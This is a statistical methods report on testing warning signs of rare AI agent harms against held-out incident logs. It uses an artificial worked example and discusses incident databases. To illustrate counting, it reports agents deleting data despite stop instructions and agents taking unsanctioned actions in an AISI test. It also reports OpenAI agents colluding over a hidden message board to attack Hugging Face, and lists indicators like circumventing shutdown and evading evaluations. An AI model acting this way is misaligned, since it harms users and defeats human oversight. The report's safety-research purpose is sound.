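# Testing candidate warning signs of rare AI harms on held-out incident data

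## The problem and a worked example

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, editing files and sending messages. A company that deploys one can keep a log of every session. Almost all sessions end harmlessly, but a very few end in serious damage. People then search the log for earlier signs that might have served as a warning, such as the agent having credentials for a live system or the user having already told it twice to stop.

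With hundreds of features to choose from, it is easy to find one that looks suspicious, but determining whether it will still precede harm next month is a statistical problem that is largely unsolved for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists among the field's gaps how forecasters could "identify indicators of emerging risks", particularly for new kinds of failure. Geneticists and drug-safety researchers have worked on the same problem for longer, and many of the useful methods come from them.

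The cleanest method would be an experiment that gives a random half of sessions the suspicious feature, withholds it from the rest, and counts the harms. For most features nobody can do this. A company could randomize which agents get live credentials, but not which users lose their patience. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*, a review for medical researchers, notes that observation is sometimes the only reasonable option, because an intervention would be unethical or nobody can manipulate the variable.

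Rare harms also require very large samples. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, ruling out an adverse event that strikes one patient in 10,000 takes some 30,000 to 50,000 patients with no events. Detecting a difference between two groups takes even more. If a harm strikes one session in 11,000 without some feature and three in 11,000 with it, then by the usual approximation a trial needs nearly 70,000 sessions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). If the feature does cause the harm, the trial causes about a dozen extra serious harms, and the analyst learns about only one feature out of hundreds. The analyst therefore has to work from the log. Medicine has the same problem, which is why *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, a guideline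 for reporting observational studies, calls such studies more suitable than randomized trials for detecting rare or late adverse effects.

### Incidents, signals and precursors

In this report, an incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm of a stated kind. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has actually happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm". Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *The Agent Incident Registry* with two cases from mid-2025. In the first, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In the second, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Only the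 Replit case meets this report's definition of an incident.

Near misses get their own category because pooling them with harms can mislead an analyst. Suppose a person has to approve every risky action. That person will catch and report many near misses, and fewer harms will follow. An analyst who pooled the two outcomes might conclude that human approval is a warning sign.

A candidate signal is a feature of a session or deployment that someone could observe before the harm and that might be more common where harm follows. In the Replit case, the code freeze and the repeated instructions would both qualify. A candidate signal is a precursor if later harm is more probable in sessions that have it than in sessions that don't. A precursor need not cause the harm. A user who types in capital letters probably doesn't make an agent delete anything, but the capitals could still serve as a warning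 because they may appear mostly in sessions that are already going wrong.

Safety engineers often use "precursor" more strictly. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* gives a workshop definition of a precursor as a step, made up of one or more events, that must occur for the accident in a given scenario to happen. Even in this field, usage is loose, and the academy's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) observes that some people include organizational and cultural shifts. A statistical precursor doesn't have to be a necessary step, and most harms may happen without it.

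The risk ratio measures a precursor's strength. It is the probability of harm when the precursor is present divided by the probability when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio of 3 means that harm is three times as probable when the precursor is present. Even with a high ratio, the risk can be tiny. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) gives the example of phone calls while driving, which may make an accident more probable without making it highly probable.

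Both halves of the risk ratio need a count of the sessions in which nothing happened, and public lists of incidents don't have one. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built shows how misleading the figures can be without that count. Among its 336 records of generative systems that themselves acted, 8% of those about assistants involved realized harm, against 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. The second share is nearly 7 times the first, but this can't be read as a risk ratio because the denominators include only catalogued records, and no one knows how many assistants or autonomous agents were running without incident at the time. The mix of sources also differs. Many records describe a researcher's demonstration or a vulnerability report, in which harm is almost always absent by construction, and such records are far less common among the fully autonomous systems. For these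 reasons, Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the registry.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports also omit sensitive material, such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Many of the interesting candidate signals would be in that material, so the analyst needs full session logs, including those from harmless sessions.

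### Two million sessions, 200 harms

The example used below is such a log. It holds 2,000,000 agent sessions, of which 200, or one in 10,000, ended in a harm of the stated kind. The analyst has drawn up 400 candidate signals, each present in 5% of harmless sessions. Ten of them triple the risk, and the other 390 are unrelated to it. The numbers are artificial. The analyst doesn't know which ten signals are real, but the reader does, so we can score each method against the truth.

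| | Real signal | Unrelated signal |
|---|---|---|
| Number among the 400 | 10 | 390 |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Share of harmless sessions showing it | 5% | 5% |
| Share of harms showing it | 13.6% | 5% |
| Expected count among the 200 harms | 27 | 10 |
| Risk of harm in sessions with it | 2.7 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk of harm in sessions without it | 0.9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 13.6% comes from a short calculation. Take 100 ordinary sessions, 5 with the signal and 95 without. If each session without it carries one unit of risk, each session with it carries three. The five contribute 15 units and the 95 contribute 95, so the signal's share of the harms is

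$$\frac{5 \times 3}{5 \times 3 + 95} = \frac{15}{110} = \frac{3}{22} \approx 13.6\%.$$

Even a real signal is absent from 86% of the harms, and about 99,990 of the roughly 100,000 sessions that show it are harmless. It would be close to useless as an alarm that stops every session showing it, but it could help a lot in deciding which sessions to examine more closely.

For now, we treat the 200 harms as independent, which is a strong assumption. If one faulty update caused 40 of them, those 40 would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 40. A later section deals with such clusters.

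### Why the harms are the scarce part

Two million sessions sounds like an enormous amount of data. For this question it is about 200 observations' worth.

To judge a signal, the analyst compares the percentage of harmless sessions in which it appears with the percentage of harms in which it appears. With nearly two million harmless sessions, the standard error of the first percentage (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.015 percentage points. With 200 harms, the standard error of the second is about 1.5 points, a hundred times larger, so nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the small number of harms. If the analyst discards 99% of the harmless sessions and keeps 20,000 as comparison sessions, which show how common the signal is when no harm occurs, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages grows by about half a percent.

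Wang proves the general version for logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome. When events are rare, the error of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events, regardless of the total number of records. An analyst can therefore discard most of the non-events and lose almost no accuracy, as long as many more non-events than events remain. Copying the rare events until they balance the non-events adds no information, and Wang shows that it can make the estimates worse.

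The same limit applies to tests. In *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) simulated a feature whose average was slightly higher among events than among non-events (by 0.2 standard deviations). When they held the number of events at 100 and increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000, the chance of detecting the difference leveled off well short of certainty. It rose quickly towards 1 when they let events make up half of every sample, so that the number of events grew too.

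In the example, the analyst would learn almost nothing more about these signals from a log of 20 million sessions with the same 200 harms. If the log had two million sessions but only 20 harms, the analyst would learn far less, as the test below shows.

### Testing one signal

The test used throughout is a one-sided exact binomial test of the share of harms that show the signal, against 5%. The analyst counts the harms with the signal; call the count $x$. If the signal has no relation to harm, each harm shows it with probability 5%, just as an ordinary session does, and $x$ behaves like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in twenty. The p-value is the probability that such a coin gives $x$ heads or more:

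$$p = \sum_{k=x}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{200-k}.$$

The test is one-sided because the analyst is looking for signals that are more common among harms. It is "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. It treats the 5% as known, which is justified because that figure comes from two million sessions.

An unrelated signal would appear in 10 of the 200 harms on average. There is a 7.8% chance that it appears in 15 or more and a 4.4% chance that it appears in 16 or more, so at the conventional 5% level the analyst flags any signal seen in at least 16. A typical real signal appears in 27, which gives a p-value of about three in a million.

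Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a signal that triples the risk, the power here is 99.5%. With 20 harms instead of 200, the threshold would be four harms and the power would be 29%, so the analyst would miss most such signals even with a log of the same length.

A p-value is easy to overinterpret. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if every assumption behind the test holds. "No effect" is only one of those assumptions. Another is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. An analyst who tests 400 candidate warning signs and reports only those that stand out violates that assumption.

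### Testing all 400

Suppose the analyst tests every signal on the whole log and flags those seen in at least 16 harms. On average, 9.95 of the ten real signals pass, but so do about 17 (4.4%) of the 390 unrelated ones. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 27 flagged signals are therefore unrelated to the harms.

The 5% level limits how often an unrelated signal passes the test, not the share of false entries on the final list, which depends on how many unrelated signals were tested. Greenland and colleagues list confusing the two among the common misreadings of a significant result. Real signals will also overlap. For example, "the agent has credentials" and "the agent can write to the database" will often go together. Overlap makes the number of false flags vary more from one log to the next, but the average stays at 17.

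More data of the same kind doesn't solve this either, because a long enough search can still find spurious associations. In *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations* (2006), researchers randomly divided all 10,674,945 residents of Ontario aged 18 to 100 into two equal cohorts. They then searched 223 common hospital diagnoses in one cohort until they found two for which people born under one astrological sign had a significantly higher probability of admission.

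The search can also be spread across many analysts, so that none of them notices it. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* counts 28 studies that each linked some factor to depression using the same US health database, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. None of the 28 corrected for the false discoveries expected from so many tests.

The second difficulty is that the estimated effects can be too large. For a signal seen in $x$ of the 200 harms, the estimated risk ratio is $19x/(200-x)$. A signal needs an $x$ of at least 16 to get onto the list, so every unrelated signal on it has an estimated ratio of at least 1.65, although its true ratio is 1. Of the 390 unrelated signals, the one seen in the most harms will typically appear in about 20 and look as if it doubled the risk. The real signal seen in the fewest harms will typically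 appear in about 20 as well, so the analyst can't tell the two apart from the log alone. The strongest-looking real signal will on average show a ratio of about 4 instead of 3, because the ten real signals are equally strong and chance determines which one ranks first. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

Both difficulties come from using the same harms twice, once to choose a signal and once to judge it. The remedy, as in the Ontario design, is to divide the log before looking at it. The analyst uses the discovery part to find and select candidate signals, and leaves the held-out part unexamined until the selected signals and their tests are fixed. If the two parts are independent, an unrelated signal that did well by chance in the discovery part is no more likely than any other unrelated signal to do well in the held-out part. A confirmed signal is one that passes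 its pre-stated test in the held-out part. The drawback is that each part holds fewer than 200 of the already scarce harms.

Before any of that, the analyst has to turn raw incident records into a table that a test can use, and work out how many of the 200 harms are independent. The analyst then chooses which part of the data to hold out and how to keep it unseen, screens the candidate signals with corrections for multiple tests, and considers whether splitting the data was worth the loss of statistical power. Once a signal has passed, the analyst still has to estimate its strength, look for biases that would appear in both parts of the data, and decide how much a confirmation establishes.

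## Turning incident records into a table that can be tested

The tests above assume a table with a row for each session, a column that marks the harms, and a column for each of the 400 candidate signals. An operator's log consists of transcripts, tool calls, support tickets and sometimes an engineer's account of what went wrong, so the analyst has to decide what goes in each cell. A bad decision can make an unrelated signal look as strong as a real one, and it will do so in both the discovery part and the held-out part, because the same rules are used to fill in both.

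### The harm

The harm column comes first, and its definition should be specific enough that two people who read the same session would mostly agree on whether it qualifies. A label like "the agent misbehaved" is too vague. For the worked example, suppose a harm means that the agent deleted or overwrote data it had no instruction to touch, and nobody could restore the data within a day. The definition also needs a starting time for the harm, such as the first destructive command, because log entries after that point can't serve as warnings.

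A broader definition of harm adds cases but can reduce the test's power. Suppose only 100 of the 200 harms are deletions and the other 100 are leaks of confidential data, and a signal triples the risk of deletion but is unrelated to leaks. On average, the signal appears in 13.6% of the deletions and 5% of the leaks, or about 19 of the 200 harms. A test on all 200 has a 78% chance of flagging it, while a test on the 100 deletions alone has an 89% chance. Pooling helps only if the harms share precursors, and the analyst has to judge that before seeing which signals do well.

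### The time window

Agents often apologize after causing harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case, collected from social media, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails, ignored several commands to stop, and later acknowledged that it had violated its instructions. An analyst who searches whole transcripts for candidate warning signs will find such confessions in many of the harm cases and in few ordinary sessions. Confessions would therefore pass any test in this report, on any held-out data, but they are useless as warnings because they come after the harm.

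Less obvious signals can also get their predictive strength from the end of the session. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) studied whether an agent's uncertainty predicts failure. Five open-weight models attempted research questions from three benchmarks, eight times per question. At each step the agent had to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also computed several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They then cut each run at one tenth of its length, two tenths and so on, and checked how well the information up to each cut separated the runs that would fail from those that would succeed.

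Their yardstick was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one failed run and one successful run at random; the AUROC is the probability that the failed one has the higher uncertainty score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{fail}} > S_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{fail}} = S_{\text{success}}).$$

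AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a score no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. At the end of the run, stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85. None of the uncertainty signals exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at nine tenths of the run. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and models that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

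Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On the benchmark with the longest runs, 87% of runs contained an explicit switch to another line of search, so low confidence at step 5 often referred to an approach the agent had dropped by step 10. Confidence before the last switch was almost uncorrelated with the outcome.

This study doesn't settle whether early warning of harm is possible. The failures were wrong answers, which made up between half and two thirds of the runs, and a deleted database may have quite different forerunners. AUROC is also a harsh measure for this purpose. A real signal in the worked example appears in 13.6% of harms and is absent from 95% of harmless sessions, which gives it an AUROC of

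$$\frac{0.136 + 0.95}{2} \approx 0.54,$$

although it triples the risk. The measure rewards a score for ranking all sessions well, and a signal that most harms lack can't do that. What does carry over is the dependence on timing. The same measurement was informative at the end and nearly worthless in the middle, so a table with a column headed "low confidence" needs a rule about when.

The rule also has to cover sessions without harm, and differences in session length can badly mislead the analyst. A network timeout unrelated to harm might occur by chance in 5% of ten-minute stretches. It would then occur in about 14% of thirty-minute stretches ($1 - 0.95^3$). If harmful sessions last thirty minutes and ordinary ones last ten, searching whole sessions will give an odds ratio of about 3.2 for timeouts (the odds ratio, explained below, is nearly the same as the risk ratio here). Timeouts would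 seem slightly more predictive than the ten real precursors.

The analyst should give every session the same amount of time to show a signal. If a harm began in minute 25, the analyst might examine minutes 10 to 20 of that session and compare them with minutes 10 to 20 of other sessions that were still running in minute 25. The five-minute gap before the harm leaves time to intervene and excludes signals that are the first steps of the harm itself, such as a command that lists the tables about to be deleted. The right lengths for the window and the gap depend on how fast the operator can react. The analyst should fix both in advance, because trying ten windows for each of 400 signals amounts to testing 4,000 signals.

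### The comparison sessions

Some signals, such as whether the agent had credentials for a live system, are easy to extract from two million sessions. Others require a person or a language model to read the transcript. The usual way to reduce this reading is case-control sampling, which epidemiologists developed for rare diseases. Researchers keep every session with a harm and a random sample of those without one.

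Sampling distorts the apparent risk of harm. If the analyst keeps 200 harms and 200 harmless sessions, half the sessions in the table are harmful, whereas in the log it was one in 10,000. The odds ratio survives this distortion. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of harms with and without the signal, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for harmless sessions. The odds ratio is then

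$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}.$$

If the analyst keeps a fraction $f$ of the harmless sessions, $c$ becomes $fc$ and $d$ becomes $fd$, and the $f$ cancels. The table below shows this for a typical real signal, which appeared in 27 of the 200 harms.

| | Harms (all kept) | Harmless: full log | Harmless: 1 in 100 | Harmless: one per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 27 | 99,990 | 1,000 | 10 |
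| Signal absent | 173 | 1,899,810 | 18,998 | 190 |
| Odds ratio | | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Ratio of apparent risks | | 2.96 | 2.91 | 1.53 |

In the full log, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio because the harm is rare both with and without the signal. The odds ratio from the sample therefore estimates the risk ratio in the log, while a risk ratio computed directly from the sample can be far too low. The formula $19x/(200-x)$ in the previous section was an odds ratio. Taking only one comparison session per harm nearly doubles the standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm, but a sample of 20,000 avoids almost all of that increase. An operator who knows $f$ can also recover the absolute risks by counting each sampled session $1/f$ times.

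The cancellation works only if $f$ is the same for harmless sessions with and without the signal. Log retention can unintentionally break this condition. For example, an operator might keep sessions with live credentials twice as long as other sessions, making them twice as likely to be available for the sample. The signal's odds among the comparison sessions would then double, and a true odds ratio of 2.97 would become 1.48. Sampling from sessions that a reviewer had already marked as suspicious would have a similar effect, because many signals also make reviewers suspicious.

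The comparison sessions must also be ones where the harm could have happened. An agent without write access, for example, can't delete files. If such sessions stay in the sample, write access and whatever usually accompanies it will look like strong warning signs of deletion, simply because deletion requires write access.

### The candidate signals

Each remaining column needs a definition that someone can apply to a session cut off at the end of its window. For example, "the user repeated an instruction at least twice" is specific enough, but "the user was losing patience" is too loose.

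Whoever applies the definition shouldn't know how the session ended. Suppose 5% of all sessions clearly show a signal and another 5% are borderline, and neither has anything to do with harm. A reader who knows about the damage looks harder, and counts the borderline cases in the harmful sessions but not in the others. The signal is now recorded in 10% of harmful sessions and 5% of comparison sessions, an odds ratio of 2.1. The safeguard is to cut every transcript before the harm, remove any incident tag, and shuffle the harmful and harmless sessions together before labelling. The same applies to a language model, which can also infer the outcome from a file name or ticket number.

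Language models now do much of this reading. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses them to classify reports from the AI Incident Database along five taxonomies. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Agreement with experts is worth checking, but it doesn't show whether the reports were classified without knowledge of the outcome. If the experts also knew the outcome, the model may just reproduce their bias.

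The list of warning signs can come from a mechanical search of the log or from people with a theory about what goes wrong. The most developed list of the second kind is probably in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It borrows the method of "indications and warning" from intelligence work, where analysts agree in advance on observable steps towards an attack. The behaviors to watch for include concealing reasoning from tools that inspect it, circumventing shutdown to finish a task, and changing behavior to evade an evaluation. The list comes with five warning levels. At level 0 nobody has observed any indicator, at level 1 the indicators appear only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in production or several research findings that point to the same indicator.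 In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

An expert list helps with multiple testing. If experts could cut the 400 candidates to 40 and keep eight of the ten real ones, the expected number of false flags would drop from 17 to between one and two, but two real signals would go untested. Whether AI experts can choose that well is unknown, because no one has checked this list against a log that includes the total number of sessions. The Institute for Security and Technology has used the list to classify events after they became public. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the security incidents of summer 2026, in which models acted against real systems without authorization, at level 2. That is a judgment about the state of the world, whereas a session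 table needs signs that a reader can look for in any session, including the harmless ones. For example, "circumvents shutdown" could become "after a permission error, the agent tried a different route to the same action".

### Collections that hold only reports

Everything so far assumes access to an operator's log, where harmless sessions can be sampled. Most people outside the AI companies have only public collections of reports that something went wrong.

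The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and files reports about it, often news stories, under that number. Editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, and Atherton counts 148 more for May to July. The increase doesn't measure a rise in harm, because some of the new entries describe older events. The database also has a very wide scope. For example, Incident 1697, listed in September, concerns a California police officer who used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

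The OECD's monitor works at a larger scale and with more automation. It takes news articles from a commercial feed and groups those that cover the same event. It then labels each event as an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if harm is only plausible, and adds a machine-written reason for the label. In 2026 it listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards. It also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, which provides a kind of denominator. That share has gone down, but it depends on what journalists write about, and nobody can turn it into a risk per session.

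The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs in London with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, looks for cases too minor or technical for the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word for scheming or a word for shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded 94.6% of the 3,391,950 results and left 183,420 posts, which the abstract of their paper calls transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post out of 9. A 5 meant clear evidence of behavior that looked misaligned or covert, with innocent explanations less plausible, though the evidence could be partial or the behavior minor. Of the posts, 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged posts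 about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained, of which 516 had a score of exactly 5 and one had an 8.

To check the model's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to detect a low false positive rate. Even a low rate matters here because only one post in 200 passed. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 that passed would be false positives.

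The count has kept growing. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the centre as putting the rate at 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and a total of more than 1,600. Nobody knows how much of the growth comes from agents behaving worse and how much from more people using them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the 4.9-fold rise in incidents between their first and last months with a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first screen. This makes it less likely that more posting explains the whole rise, but it doesn't show how many sessions there were.

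Counts from different collections can't be added or compared. The OECD monitor picked up the Observatory's July figure from a news story and recorded it as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which covers more than 300 incidents. Few of those would count as incidents under this report's definition, because the Observatory requires evidence of scheming or related behavior but does not require any particular harm.

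The worst problem with using the Observatory's data to test warning signs is that it selected posts partly for those same signs, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or a user reacting with alarm. If an analyst finds that ignored instructions are common among these cases, that result reflects the search terms used to find the posts.

The companies' own disclosures have the same gap. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that when OpenAI published six cases of misbehavior by its models, it warned against treating them as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. Parekh (2026), a newsletter in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September, far more than the Observatory had found. The labs presumably also know how many sessions those episodes came from.

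### What reports alone can yield

Drug-safety researchers have long worked with reports of this kind. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected drug reactions. Such schemes don't record how many people took a drug without trouble, so the standard method is to calculate a reporting odds ratio, which uses reports of other reactions in place of those people.

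A hypothetical public collection contains 1,000 reports about agents, of which 100 concern deleted data and 900 concern other problems. The user had told the agent to stop in 24 of the deletion reports and in 90 of the others.

| | Deletion reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| User had said stop | 24 | 90 |
| User had not | 76 | 810 |

The reporting odds ratio is

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{24/76}{90/810} \approx 2.8.$$

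The standard error of the log odds ratio is $\sqrt{1/24 + 1/76 + 1/90 + 1/810} \approx 0.26$, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.7 to 4.7. The interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the association.

The 2.8 means that an ignored stop command appears more often in reports of deletion than in reports of other problems. It doesn't show that deletion is more likely after a stop command. Stop commands may often prevent the other problems, such as unauthorized purchases, so that fewer of those reports mention one. Or people may be more eager to post about a deletion if they had told the agent to stop, because it makes a better story. If an ignored command makes a deletion 2.8 times as likely to reach the collection and doesn't affect the reporting of other problems, the whole result is an artifact of reporting.

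A reporting odds ratio can also completely miss the most useful kind of general warning sign, one that makes every type of harm more probable by the same factor. Suppose a stop command is a sign that a session is in trouble, and deletions, leaks and unauthorized purchases are all three times as probable after one. Both counts in the table's upper row then triple, so their ratio stays the same and the reporting odds ratio is 1.

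The reporting odds ratio also doesn't approximate a risk ratio, even within the collection, because the outcome isn't rare there. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, for example, the nearly sevenfold difference between assistants and fully autonomous systems becomes an odds ratio of 13.5. Drug regulators treat a high reporting odds ratio as a reason to look for better data. An AI analyst can do the same, using public reports to choose candidate signals and then testing them on an operator's log.

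### Near misses as a substitute

An analyst whose log contains few harms can also predict a milder, more common outcome. Suppose the log also contains 2,000 near misses, in which the agent issued a destructive command and a permission check or a person blocked it. A signal that raises the risk of harm by only 30% has about a 21% chance of passing the one-sided test on 200 harms. If it raises the risk of near misses by the same 30%, a test on the 2,000 near misses has about an 85% chance of detecting it.

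Pooling near misses with harms relies on the strong assumption that minor and serious events have the same causes in similar proportions, and that luck or a last safeguard decides which occurs. Safety researchers call this the common cause hypothesis. If it is false, adding near misses can make the test less reliable. Suppose a signal triples the risk of harm but is unrelated to near misses. The test almost always detects it using the 200 harms alone, but only about half the time using all 2,200 events, because the near misses far outnumber the harms. A signal that precedes only near misses will pass the pooled test easily, and people may spend months watching for it.

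Accident research offers some support for the hypothesis. The National Academy of Engineering's 2004 volume on accident precursors opens with disasters that followed similar but less serious incidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the crash of the Concorde. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and burst tires had damaged Concordes before. These cases show that the same mechanism can produce both a near miss and a catastrophe, but not how often it does, because the volume starts from the disasters and looks back. Foam came off on many shuttle flights that landed safely, which is partly why NASA's managers came to accept the foam loss.

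Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They point out that earlier writers had confused it with the claim, which goes back to the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich, that serious and minor events occur in a fixed ratio. Either claim could be true without the other. They classified the causes of events on UK railways into 21 types and compared events that ended in injury or death, events that ended in damage, and near misses. Only three types had significantly different shares across the three groups, which they regard as qualified support for the hypothesis.

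"Qualified" seems right. With 21 tests at the 5% level, about one significant difference would turn up by chance, so three are weak evidence of real differences. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two shares are equal, particularly when serious accidents are few. AI agents also lack the railways' stable technology and century of practice in describing failures.

The Observatory relies on a version of the same hypothesis when it calls the behaviors it collected precursors to more serious scheming. Most of the harm in its cases was limited or easy to undo. Such behavior may develop into something worse, but the Observatory's data contain no catastrophic cases to check this against.

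An operator can use its own log to check whether near misses and harms show the same warning signs. For each signal found in the near misses, the analyst compares the share of near misses that have it with the share of harms that do. With 200 harms the comparison will be rough, but it will reveal a difference as large as 14% of near misses against 5% of harms. It is safer to draw candidate signals from the near misses and keep only those that pass a test on the harms. The analyst should also record what prevented harm in each near miss, since the near misses may come mainly from sessions with a working permission check and the harms from sessions without one.

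## Counting independent incidents in a clustered log

The calculations so far have treated the 200 harms as independent, but harms in real logs rarely are. If one faulty update makes an agent delete five customers' data, all five sessions ran the same software with the same settings, so most signals that appear in one will appear in the other four. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether repeats of a failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that affects many people or deployments.

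To measure the damage agents do, an analyst should count all five deletions, because five customers lost data. But to learn whether a signal precedes deletion, the analyst should count the five as one, because they didn't come about separately. The five sessions form an episode, which is a group of incidents or sessions that share an origin and so can't be counted as independent.

### How incidents come to depend on one another

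The simplest form of dependence is several reports of one event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database that covered only 815 incidents, an average of nearly five reports each. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the database, notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. Duplicates can be hard to recognize. After a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated, and another that 24 were sent to the hospital.

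A single fault can also harm many users. The AI Incident Database calls an event a variant if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an incident already listed. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), the category exists because every new entry takes editors time, and they can't document every similar event in depth. One entry may therefore stand for a single event with thirty reports or for dozens of similar events.

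Sessions at unconnected companies may still share a model version, a prompt template or a task. A few firms also dominate public incident collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents. In such data, a peculiarity of one company's products can look like a feature of AI incidents in general.

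Agents can also influence each other. If one agent leaves files or messages where others find them, later misbehavior may result from the first case.

Finally, reports come in bursts, because one serious incident makes people search for more. The UK's AI Security Institute began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed after an agent misbehaved in one of its tests in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Such a search tends to find cases like the one that prompted it, so the features they share partly reflect the search. A burst of reports can also be mistaken for an increase in harm. Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from three public databases into 9,001 incidents, and more than half had no record of when the harm began, so the researchers had to use the date under which a database listed the incident.

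### Two cases from July 2026

Possible incident counts can differ widely, as in the AISI test. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. It found no resulting real-world harm, so this report classes the actions as near misses.

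Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 79 runs of other models. If all runs were independent, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

But the runs weren't independent. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviors that arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent left public messages that offered collaboration and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. If all nine Mythos 5 runs share one origin, the test contains two independent events, one for each model, and gives almost no evidence about which model is more prone to such behavior. If only some do, the number of independent events is between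 two and ten. It can't be 19, because several actions in one run are steps in the same attempt.

The other case is much larger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated over an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

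This is one event for someone who wants to know what precedes such a breach. A table with a row for each session would list 700 harms, and anything the attackers had in common, such as the evaluation they were in, would look like a very strong warning sign.

The 700 agents are more useful for studying what makes an agent join an attack already under way. The analyst can compare them with the 500 agents that used the board but didn't attack. These comparisons aren't independent, because the agents recruited each other. When METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent. Any signal found this way would also come from a single attack, so the analyst couldn't tell whether it would recur in another.

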